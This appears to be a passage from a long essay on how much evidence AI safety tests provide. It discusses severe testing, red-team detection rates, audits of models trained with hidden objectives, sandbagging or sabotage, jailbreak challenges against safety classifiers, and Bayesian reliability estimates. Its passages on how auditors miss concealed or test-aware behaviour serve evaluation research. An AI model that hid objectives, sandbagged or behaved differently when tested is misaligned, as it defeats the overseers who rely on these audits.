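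Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, an excerpt from her book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, argues that Popper needed severe tests but could not say that any test was severe. A severe test is one that reliably exposes false claims, and a strict follower of Popper never justifies a method as reliable. Mayo accepts the induction needed to do so. She regards a test's chance of catching an error as a real property of the test that people can investigate, like the accuracy of a thermometer. Her conclusions are more modest than Popper's. As Rubin notes, her severe tests directly support only local claims about a particular experimental set-up, so the company would learn about this version of the assistant on tasks drawn in this way.

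### Detection rates and false alarms

The testers could calculate severity because they drew their tasks at random. A red team instead chooses inputs to cause failures. If five experts spend a week trying and failing to trick the assistant into deleting a file, nobody can calculate their chance of success from the number of messages they sent.

Kaur describes such a procedure by two rates. The detection rate, q₁, is how often a campaign produces a failure when the system has the fault. The false-alarm rate, q₀, is how often it reports one when the system is acceptable. After n independent campaigns that all come up clean, the evidence against the fault, measured in bits, is

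n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Each bit of evidence against a fault halves the odds that the system has it. If a faulty assistant passes a campaign 10 per cent of the time and an acceptable one passes 90 per cent of the time, one pass divides the odds of a fault by nine, which is 3.17 bits. Kaur compares this with a fixed list of prompts on which a risky model fails one in 1,000 and an acceptable model fails one in 2,000. Testers would need about 4,400 such prompts without a failure to get the same amount of evidence.

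A different red team might also find the fault 90 per cent of the time but raise an alarm on 85 per cent of acceptable assistants. A clean campaign would then have a probability of 10 per cent for a faulty assistant and 15 per cent for an acceptable one, so it would divide the odds of a fault by only 1.5. Five clean campaigns would provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign by the more discriminating team. (Kaur invented these rates as illustrations.) The severity is the same for one clean campaign by either team, since both would have found the fault nine times in ten. The problem is Mayo's other condition, because a clean result agrees poorly with the claim that the assistant is acceptable if acceptable assistants rarely produce one.

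Red teams usually report their attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Even a high rate can be useless for telling faulty systems from acceptable ones. If a team succeeds against 90 per cent of both, neither a success nor a failure is evidence of which kind it is testing.

The success rate may also count attacks that did not work. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming program that reported a large number of successes against a model. People who read the replies found that most were refusals, which the scoring program had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. Such simple scorers flag about 90 per cent of real successes but also about 30 per cent of harmless replies. If one attack in 100 works, such a scorer will report a success rate of about 31 per cent, and only 3 per cent of the replies it flags will be real successes.

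### Audits of models with planted faults

Testers can measure the detection rate with a positive control, a system they know has the fault. For the file assistant, engineers could train a copy to delete a file whenever somebody mentions a full disk, and give it to the red team without saying what is wrong with it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them, and that without this rate nobody can judge how much evidence a clean result provides. To measure the false-alarm rate, testers need a system they know is acceptable, which is harder to find.

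Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known audit with a positive control, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give the answers it predicted the automated graders in its training would score highly, including answers that exploited the graders' flaws at the user's expense. They also trained it not to disclose this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Four teams are far too few to give a detection rate, but the results suggest that a clean report deserves less weight when the auditors could only converse with the model.

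AI auditors can repeat this audit from scratch, which people cannot do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used the audited model while developing the auditor, so the auditor might do worse on an unfamiliar model. Another auditor, which searched broadly for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours, with people reviewing the conversations it produced.

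A detection rate also depends on how the fault was planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They planted some behaviours by training on conversations that demonstrated them and others by training on documents that described them. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. With that tool, its success rate was 87 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. The tool helped much less on models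 that had learned from demonstrations, and its advantage largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession.

A company could get almost any detection rate it liked by choosing which planted faults to use as positive controls. The faults that matter most in a commercial system are ones nobody planted, and it is unknown which of the 56 models' faults they resemble. The auditor also knew that every model had a planted fault, so the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

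*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included acceptable models for this reason. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared two models that did this and three that did not, though it gave those three odd habits that might look suspicious. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three acceptable models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. The researchers say they had too few models to estimate detection rates. If rates like those in the first round held in general, though, a flag from this team would be slight evidence that a model was not sandbagging.

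Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way, with a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two models without this training. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to examine the results and identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97 per cent of being a saboteur and each of the others less than 50 per cent. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained evidence of the other two, but the summaries did not show it.

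The audit caught all three saboteurs, but a procedure with a detection rate of only 37 per cent would do the same in one audit out of 20. It also cleared both innocent models, which by the same standard is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78 per cent. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the audit is a fairly good test of the claim that a model is not openly sabotaging its developer, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to that. If a real model behaves better when it notices signs of a test, and the controls do not, then the detection rate measured on the controls is too high for the real model.

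### A safeguard that survived thousands of hours

Companies often describe how hard someone tried to break a system instead of how likely the attempt was to succeed. In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They had invited outside experts to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer a set of ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more searching, with prizes of up to $15,000. None of them found a method that got full answers to all ten questions.

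Popper would have approved of this test, because the participants were independent and had money to gain by refuting the claim. But the version that survived also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. Within a week, 339 participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

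Strictly, the public refuted a claim about a different system. Popper's rule that a modified theory must start again without its old corroboration would have been good advice here. The challenge also gives a rough idea of how severe the original test was. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks in a safeguard like the second one at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. In 3,000 hours, they would find none about 44 per cent of the time, so the original test, despite its thousands of hours, would have had only about a 56 per cent chance of exposing a safeguard as weak as the one the public broke. This estimate rests on a single success, and the two groups had different skills and different questions, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

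*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a later version. Red teams made 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours of testing had only a 37 per cent chance of revealing one. The attackers may have been better than the public by then, which would make the test more severe. A reader could judge this if the same people had also attacked the version that the public broke, which can serve as a positive control because it is known to be breakable.

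### Selective reporting and preregistration

The severity is 0.95 only if the company would have reported a bad result. Suppose it runs three separate tests of 3,000 tasks each and publishes only one with no failures. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test, but a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of passing at least one of the three. The published record is the same, but its severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Rubin uses the same figures to explain Mayo's view.

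The company can lower severity without hiding anything. Suppose its engineers produce up to twenty versions of the assistant, each of which fails once in 1,000 tasks, and release the first that completes 3,000 tasks without a deletion. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty will pass, so the severity is only 0.36.

A company can also choose its claim after seeing the results. Suppose testers try 100 tasks in each of twenty kinds of folder, and the assistant loses a file in an average of one task in 100, whatever the kind of folder. They will see about twenty failures, but about seven kinds of folder will have a clean record by luck. If the company then announces that the assistant has never lost a file from payroll, contracts or five other kinds of folder, the announcement is true. But an assistant with this failure rate would almost always have a clean record in some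 kinds of folder, so the announcement has practically no severity. Mayo calls such results "bad evidence, no test". She quotes the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data, which said that a study must give facts that might refute a hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it.

Many scientists now preregister their studies by publishing a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses beforehand. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that this lets others judge how severe a test was, because they can compare the plan with the report and see what is missing. He and his colleagues recommend that the plan include code that evaluates the data automatically. This would suit tests of AI systems, which a program usually scores already.

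One of Rubin's two objections is that preregistration adds nothing to severity in Popper's sense. Popper measured severity with a ratio that depends only on the claim, the results and the accepted background knowledge, so it stays the same however many other tests the researcher ran and whatever the motive for reporting this one. Popper knew that scientists were biased towards their own theories but thought this mattered little, because rivals with other biases would attack those theories. Mayo answers that Popper required a sincere attempt to find flaws, and that people who pick out favourable results are not making one. Rubin replies that this requirement was about the test, not the researcher's state of mind. Popper meant that the result should be improbable given existing knowledge and that the test should set the claim against a serious rival, and outsiders can check both without seeing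 a preregistered plan.

This is a persuasive reading of Popper, but it relies on rivals being able to repeat the test. Other laboratories can rerun a psychology experiment they doubt, but outsiders often can't rerun a company's tests of an unreleased AI system, and they have no way to learn about the two tests it did not publish. If the company filed its plan with a regulator in advance, outsiders would at least know that there were three tests.

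Rubin also argues that, even for severity in Mayo's sense, preregistration fails if researchers may depart from the plan, and most do. He cites reviews in which between 59 and 93 per cent of preregistered psychology studies had at least one deviation, and he puts the average over five fields at about three-quarters. Researchers often deviate for good reasons, such as an assumption that turns out not to hold. But Mayo's severity also depends on what the procedure would have done with other data. If researchers would have changed the analysis in unknown ways for other samples, nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure passes false claims. Lakens thinks colleagues can still judge whether a particular change raised or lowered severity by looking at the other analyses the researcher could have defended and what they show.

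A plan still helps readers when testers may deviate from it, though Rubin is right that the exact severity is then lost. If the company planned 3,000 tasks, dropped 40 because of a power cut and says so, readers can recalculate the severity assuming that the dropped tasks included failures, which they couldn't do if they had never heard of those tasks. Rubin also allows that a fixed plan can work well in industrial quality control, where testers know what matters and what consequences errors have. A release test for a file assistant is closer to that than to research on an unsettled theory, so his objection is weaker there.

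### A severe test of what an algorithm predicts

The severity of a test also depends on which claim is assumed true until the data reject it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) builds on Mayo's idea to test whether an algorithm predicts what its developers intended. A law school, for example, may want to predict which applicants will succeed as students, but worry that the algorithm is really picking out applicants of one race or gender. Success can't be observed directly, so the test uses first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam as stand-ins. It starts from the assumption that the algorithm predicts gender (or race) at least as well as it predicts these outcomes. The algorithm passes only if the data reject that assumption, with at most a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly. Having little data therefore makes a pass less likely, whereas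 a company that reports only "no failures found" is more likely to get that result if it tests less.

Coston trained an algorithm on admission-test scores and college grades to predict first-year law-school grades, then compared its errors across several outcomes, including gender and race. The algorithm passed on gender, which was the outcome it predicted worst for 46 per cent of the students and best for only 2 per cent. It failed on race, which it predicted best for 91 per cent. A version trained to contain no information about race also failed.

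The failure on race is weaker evidence than it looks. In these data 93 per cent of the students are white, so anyone can predict race with a small average error by giving every student a 93 per cent chance of being white. Whether a student's grades are above the median is roughly a coin toss, which is much harder to predict. A score that contained no information about race would therefore probably have failed too, which in Kaur's terms is a very high false-alarm rate. Another of Coston's figures is better evidence. Given one white and one non-white student at random, the algorithm ranks the white student higher 89 per cent of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades, which it was trained to tell apart, it ranks the student with the better grades higher 63 per cent of the time.

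Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, to see whether it predicts a new arrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25 or being black. It clearly failed for age. For race, the probability of such a favourable result under the worst-case assumption was 0.0255. COMPAS would have passed if Coston had run only one test, with a limit of 0.05. Because there were two, a standard correction for multiple tests lowered the limit to 0.025, and COMPAS narrowly failed. Without such a correction, people could test an algorithm against many characteristics and publish only the ones on which it passed.

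Coston calls a failed test inconclusive and warns against an "inverse fallacy". The test guarantees that an algorithm with the defect will probably fail. This does not mean that an algorithm that fails probably has the defect, because a sound one may fail for lack of data.

### Severely tested but improbable

The main philosophical objection to severity rests on the same distinction between two probabilities. Suppose only one assistant in 100 is sound, and a release test passes every sound assistant and 5 per cent of the faulty ones. When an assistant passes, the claim "this assistant is sound" has passed with a severity of 0.95. But of 10,000 assistants, all 100 sound ones and 495 of the 9,900 faulty ones will pass, so only about 17 per cent of those that pass are sound. The philosopher Colin Howson used cases like this in the 1990s to argue that Mayo's account ignores base rates, and so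 leads people to accept claims that are probably false.

Mayo replies with the example of Isaac, a student from a town where hardly anyone is ready for college. Isaac does very well on a set of tests that unready students seldom pass. Reasoning from the base rate, we would conclude that he is probably not ready, but that a student with the same scores from a town with more ready students probably is. Mayo objects that nobody has tested the claim that Isaac is unready. Base-rate reasoning would give the same verdict for almost every student from his town, including those who are ready, so it has hardly any chance of showing that the verdict is wrong. In her view, the share of ready students is a fact about the town and not evidence about Isaac. She is interested in how improbable it is that a false claim would have passed these tests, and much less in how plausible the claim is by itself.

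This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what Isaac's results show, but a regulator has to decide which assistants to allow. If the regulator approves every one that passes, 83 per cent of the approved assistants will be faulty, however severe the test was. The regulator needs the base rate, or a second independent test, which would raise the share of approved assistants that are sound to about 80 per cent. For a new kind of AI system, however, there may be no similar systems from which to estimate a base rate, so the figure of one in 100 would be only someone's opinion.

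Some statisticians who accept the need for severe tests would measure severity with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that averages over the possible values of any quantity a hypothesis leaves open, such as the exact failure rate. In *Severe Testing: Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo argues that Bayes factors cannot measure severity, because they compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses and ignore what else the researchers might have found and reported. Suppose the company runs three tests and publishes only the clean one. That result is 20 times as probable if the assistant never fails as it is if the assistant fails once in 1,000 tasks, however many tests the company ran.

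A Bayesian can answer that the reader's evidence is that the company *published* a clean test. If the reader knows that the company would have published any clean test out of three, publication is certain for a perfect assistant and has a probability of 14 per cent for the careless one, a ratio of about 7. So Bayes factors can reflect selective reporting if someone knows about it and includes it in the calculation. Mayo thinks an account of evidence should require people to look for selective reporting.

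Robert, a Bayesian statistician, makes a different objection, that Mayo's second condition has a problem she has long complained of in Bayesian methods. Bayesians must say how probable the results would be if a claim were false, when "false" may include theories that nobody has thought of. Her condition refers to what the test would have produced if the claim were false, so she needs those probabilities too. For a claim about a failure rate, she can take the worst case, a rate exactly at the limit. The claim that an assistant leaves files alone because it is aligned with its developers' intentions has no such limit. It could be false in ways that the release test would expose nine times in ten and in others that the test would never expose, and the company cannot state a severity until it says which it means.

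## Bayesian confirmation: how far clean trials raise the probability of a claim

A regulator who must approve or refuse an assistant needs the probability that it is sound, which the severity of a test does not provide. Bayesian methods do provide it, as long as someone supplies a prior. For a Bayesian, evidence confirms a claim when it raises the claim's probability. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, measures the degree of confirmation by the size of the rise:

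s(h | e) = P(h | e) − P(h)

Here h is the hypothesis, e is the evidence, and a negative s means that the evidence counts against the hypothesis. Evidence can confirm a claim and still leave it improbable. If clean trials raise the probability that the assistant never deletes a file without authorisation from 0.10 to 0.103, they have confirmed the claim, but a customer would be unwise to rely on it.

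### From a clean record to the next million tasks

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a run of successes should raise the probability of another success. He imagined an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and therefore treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. (Popper's figure of n/(n + 2) for the corroboration of a law rests on the same assumption.) If the failure rate is r, then n independent trials all come up clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of r gives

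P(n clean trials) = ∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1)

There is also a way to see this without calculus. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 to fix the failure rate, then draw another for each trial, and count the trial as a failure if its number is lower than the rate. The record is clean only if the rate is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers, and each number has the same chance of being the lowest. For the next m trials to be clean as well, the rate must be the lowest of n + m + 1 numbers. Dividing one probability by the other gives

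P(next m trials clean | first n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m is 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 3,000 clean trials, the probability that the file assistant completes its next task safely is 3001/3002, or about 0.9997. The probability that it safely completes all the tasks in a day of a million is 3001/1,003,001, or about 0.003. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.9997 while expecting about 333 unauthorised deletions a day. That expectation follows from the average of the possible failure rates, weighted by their probabilities, which is one in 3,002. The chance of a clean day is as high as 0.003 only because there is about a 0.003 probability that the true failure rate is below one in a million.

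If m and n are both 3000, the formula gives 3001/6001, or almost one half. On Laplace's assumption, a long clean record gives a roughly even chance of another clean record equally long.

### Software that must almost never fail

Regulators of civil aircraft wanted some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this a reasonable thing to want, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They denied that anyone could show beforehand that complex software met the requirement. (Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year.)

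Their main calculation is Laplace's result with hours in place of trials. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). An observer with no other information must therefore see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion.

An observer with other information can start from a more favourable prior, but nearly all of the final confidence then has to come from that prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million without failure. In one of their examples, this person must have given a million failure-free hours a probability of 0.458 before the test, which raised it to 0.5. In another, the prior probability is 0.499.

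A company's good record with a few earlier products probably can't justify such a strong prior. If its methods have produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, the rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will also be reliable enough. For the third version of a model, after two successful ones, that is only 3/4. Even this is probably too high, because Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity between programs that could show whether the new version is close enough to the old ones. The calculation also assumes that the earlier versions were reliable enough, not just that nobody noticed a failure.

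Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the program had run for 6,380 units of time by its fortieth failure, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure it had run for 74,364 units, almost twelve times as long, but the estimated average time to the next failure had grown just under fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer failures.

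Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results were only as good as the test equipment and the program that decided what counted as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on, and a newer reactor design needed one in a billion.

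### Why "never" can have a probability of zero

Laplace's assumption gives even lower probabilities to universal claims. However long the clean record is, the probability that the assistant will complete the next m tasks without a failure falls towards zero as m grows. It is below one in a million for ten years at a million tasks a day, and zero for an unlimited number of tasks.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of confirmation in the 1940s and 1950s, ran into this problem with a whole family of priors. When each trial has two possible outcomes, his systems give the next trial after n clean ones a probability of

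(n + λ/2)/(n + λ)

of being clean. The number λ sets how slowly the observer learns from experience, and λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any positive value of λ, the probability that infinitely many trials are all clean is zero, both before and after any finite amount of evidence. Carnap answered that people do not need a law to hold everywhere, only in the next few cases they will meet, and his systems do give high probabilities to those. An engineer building one bridge might accept this answer. It is less use to a company whose product will meet a million cases tomorrow.

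Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that scientists do become confident in general laws, so a theory of probability that forbids this starts from the wrong prior. He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving every law a positive initial probability, with higher probabilities for simpler laws. This is possible even for infinitely many laws, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built the same idea into systems like Carnap's. He divided probability first among general statements about which kinds of things exist, and then among individual cases. A second number, α, controls how much evidence it takes to make a law probable. If α is infinite, the result is Carnap's system again, but for any finite α, enough favourable evidence brings the probability of the simplest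 surviving law arbitrarily close to 1.

If Popper was right to give universal laws a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it. But the mathematics of probability does not require that prior, so the disagreement is about which prior to start with. A positive prior also doesn't settle which universal claim to believe. Clean trials in December cannot change the odds between "the system never misbehaves" and "the system never misbehaves until 1 January", because both claims predict them. Anyone who finds the first claim more probable after the trials must have found it more probable before them. Nelson Goodman made this kind of rival claim famous with his invented colour word "grue".

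### What the claim is up against

Suppose the company follows Jeffreys and gives "it never fails" a prior probability of 0.1. The posterior also depends on how probable 3,000 clean trials would be if the claim were false, so the company must say what it expects in that case.

| If the assistant does sometimes fail, its failure rate is | Probability of 3,000 clean trials in that case | Probability of "never" afterwards |
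|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally probable | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.741 | 0.130 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.970 | 0.103 |

In the top row, following Jeffreys and setting aside a tenth of the prior for "never" raises the probability of a clean day from 0.003, its value under Laplace's prior alone, to 0.997 on the same evidence. This increase depends on an alternative that nobody believes. Spreading the failure rate evenly gives a faulty assistant an even chance of botching more than half its tasks, and only one chance in 1,000 of failing less often than once in 1,000 tasks. The trials rule out the assistants that fail often, which make up nearly all of this alternative, so their probability moves to "never".

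Engineers at a competent company would worry about a rare fault. If the alternative to "never" is a failure rate of one in 100,000, an assistant with that fault would still have a 97 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so a clean record barely raises the probability of "never". The company would need about 514,000 clean trials to raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.95. Ordinary use would produce that many in roughly half a day, but customers would bear the risk of any failure.

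A company can make the claim that its assistant never fails look well confirmed by comparing it only with the hypothesis that the assistant would fail almost immediately in testing. To judge a high posterior probability for a universal claim, a reader needs to know how much prior probability was given to failure rates that the test was unlikely to detect.

### Reasoning from the least favourable prior

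Few people could say how probable they consider every possible failure rate. An assessor may have good grounds for being 75 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, but no opinion about how that 75 per cent is spread over the lower rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that choosing a convenient probability distribution to fill the gap adds assumptions that nobody has justified. These assumptions may do no harm when the data contain many failures, but the conclusion can depend on them when there are few or none.

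Their answer is conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the result from the least favourable one. The steps for the file assistant are as follows.

1. The assessor states a starting belief, for example a probability of 0.75 that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000.
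2. The company states the claim it wants to support, for example that the rate is below one in 1,000.
3. The assessor puts the 0.75 where it does the claim least good. A good assistant is least likely to produce a clean record if its rate is as high as the belief allows, so the whole 0.75 goes on exactly one in 10,000.
4. The remaining 0.25 goes where it does most harm. A bad assistant is most likely to produce a clean record if it only just violates the claim, so the whole 0.25 goes on a rate a hair above one in 1,000.
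5. The assessor applies Bayes' rule to these two possibilities.

After 3,000 clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least

(0.75 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) / (0.75 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ + 0.25 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) = 0.978

Any other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives a figure at least this high, so a critic who accepts that belief and the independence of the trials has to accept the figure too. If the starting belief were 0.1, the figure would be 0.62.

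The method also identifies claims that the test does little or nothing to support. If the company claims a rate below one in 9,000, the least favourable bad assistant is almost as reliable as the least favourable good one, and the 3,000 trials raise the probability only from 0.75 to 0.756. If it claims a rate below one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability is zero, because the assessor's belief does not rule out an assistant that fails exactly once in 10,000 tasks.

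The least favourable prior depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found it for the question of whether the next m tasks will all go well. Under Laplace's prior, which they used for comparison, 4,602 clean trials give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probability that Laplace's prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and used the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities. The same confidence then required between 39,294 and 46,861 clean trials, depending on where they drew the boundaries between the ranges. Assuming the exact shape of Laplace's prior therefore removes about nine-tenths of the testing that would otherwise be needed.

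Their formulas also cover an assessor who thinks the software may be perfect. Suppose the company's assessor gives "never fails" a probability of 0.1 and says nothing more. After 3,000 clean trials, the worst case for the next day is that the software, if faulty, has a failure rate of about one in 120,000. The probability of a clean day is therefore at least about 0.102. The rare fault in the bottom row of the table above was close to this worst case, and the 0.997 in the top row depended on a belief about faulty assistants that this assessor does not hold.

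This caution can go further than seems sensible. If the assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, and one trial fails, Salako and Muhammad's method gives a probability of zero for any future run of clean tasks, even after a million successes. The assessor's stated beliefs permit a prior that puts all the probability of the lower range on a failure rate of exactly 0 and the rest on rates close to 1. The failed trial rules out a rate of 0, and no number of successes can make moderate rates probable, because the prior gives them no probability. Salako and Muhammad defend the result as a fair picture of how little the assessor has said. It does at least show that the assessor needs evidence that the assistant's failure rate is well below 1, even if the assistant is imperfect.

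### When a clean record arouses suspicion

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the case where an assessor is fairly sure, but not certain, of this. They described the trials by two numbers, the failure rate and the probability that another failure follows a failure. If a failure is more likely after another failure, the results cluster. In the extreme case, every trial has the same result as the one before, so either all the trials succeed or all of them fail. An assistant with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would then produce a clean record with probability 0.999, however many trials were run.

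The table applies their idea to the file assistant, with the same starting belief (0.75 for a rate of at most one in 10,000) and claim (a rate below one in 1,000) as before. In the right-hand column, the assessor also assigns a probability of 0.05 to the results clustering. The least favourable prior puts all of this 0.05 on an assistant that barely violates the claim and whose results never change within a series.

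| Clean trials | Probability of the claim if the trials are certainly independent | Probability with a 5 per cent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.999 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | Above 0.999 | Below 0.001 |

With the doubt, confidence rises, peaks at about 0.90 and then falls towards zero, even though every trial is a success. Salako and Zhao found the same pattern for several priors. Confidence falls because a good assistant with a failure rate of one in 10,000 should fail about ten times in 100,000 trials. A record with no failures is then very improbable for that assistant, while clustering explains it as well as before. In practice, such a record might mean that the tasks were all easy or that the checking program was broken.

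*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) showed that a record with a few failures can justify more confidence than a clean one. Suppose an assistant is one of three kinds: a good one that fails independently once in 10,000 tasks, a bad one that fails independently once in 1,000, or a bad one whose results never change. Their prior probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. After 30,000 clean trials, the probability that the assistant is good falls to 0.43. After 30,000 trials with three scattered failures, it is practically certain that the assistant is good. The failures rule out the assistant whose results never change, and there are far too few of them for one that fails once in 1,000 tasks. They also show that the test can detect a failure, as a positive control would.

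Salako and Zhao's results are less extreme, because their assessor does not limit the possibilities to three. After a failure, the least favourable prior shifts from perfect clustering to strong clustering, and each further failure greatly increases the number of successes needed. An assessor who starts out believing too strongly in clustering may never become confident.

Confidence does not collapse if the assessor thinks the assistant may be perfect, because a perfect assistant is as likely as a broken test to produce an endless clean record. If the assessor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the assistant never failing and 0.05 to clustering, confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 levels off at about 0.93. More trials cannot raise it further, but other evidence can. Testers can delete some files to see whether the checker notices, and compare their tasks with those that customers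 set. If these checks reduce the doubt in the table from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the probability of the claim after 30,000 clean trials rises from 0.43 to 0.88.

### Popper and Miller's argument

So far, the dispute has been about how much clean trials raise the probability of a claim. Popper and David Miller (1983) argued in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* that even when the probability rises, the rise is not inductive.

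Any hypothesis h is logically equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e", where e is the evidence. The measure of support then splits exactly into two terms:

s(h | e) = s(h or e | e) + s(h or not e | e)

The evidence implies "h or e", so it raises that statement's probability to 1. The other statement amounts to "if e, then h". Its probability always falls, or at best stays the same, because

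s(h or not e | e) = −(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e))

In the earlier test in many languages, a clean result with a probability of 0.20 raised the probability of "never, in any language" from 0.10 to 0.50, so the support is 0.40. Since the claim implies the clean result, "h or e" is equivalent to "the result is clean", whose probability rises from 0.20 to 1, a gain of 0.80. The probability of "if the result is clean, the claim is true" falls from 0.90 to 0.50, a loss of 0.40. Popper and Miller regard this second statement as the part of the claim that goes beyond the evidence, so on their reading the test counted against that part and supported only the statement that the result is clean.

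Nobody disputes the algebra, but Eells objects to calling a statement's gain in probability purely deductive just because the evidence implies the statement. He gives two examples with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In both, the part of the hypothesis that supposedly goes beyond the evidence loses 0.2 in probability. The part the evidence implies gains 0.3 in the first example, so the evidence supports the hypothesis overall, but only 0.1 in the second, so the evidence counts against it. Logic alone can't account for this difference. The size of the gain depends on how improbable the statement was beforehand, and Eells takes such a change of belief in response to experience to be what induction is about.

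Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reviews the debate and locates the argument's weak point in its claim that "if e, then h" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Most of what a hypothesis implies follows from neither e nor "if e, then h" alone. For example, the claim that the assistant never deletes without authorisation implies that it will not do so tomorrow. That prediction doesn't follow from a clean test today, or from "if the test was clean, the claim is true", but only from the two together. The prediction surely goes beyond today's evidence, yet Popper and Miller's division leaves it out of the part that is supposed to contain everything that does.

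They replied in 1987 that such examples do not show evidence raising the probability of a statement that shares no logical consequences with it. Intellectual Mathematics answers that this is true but follows directly from their formula, so it does not defend their way of dividing up a hypothesis. They also challenged their critics to find a better definition of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and at least two philosophers have since tried.

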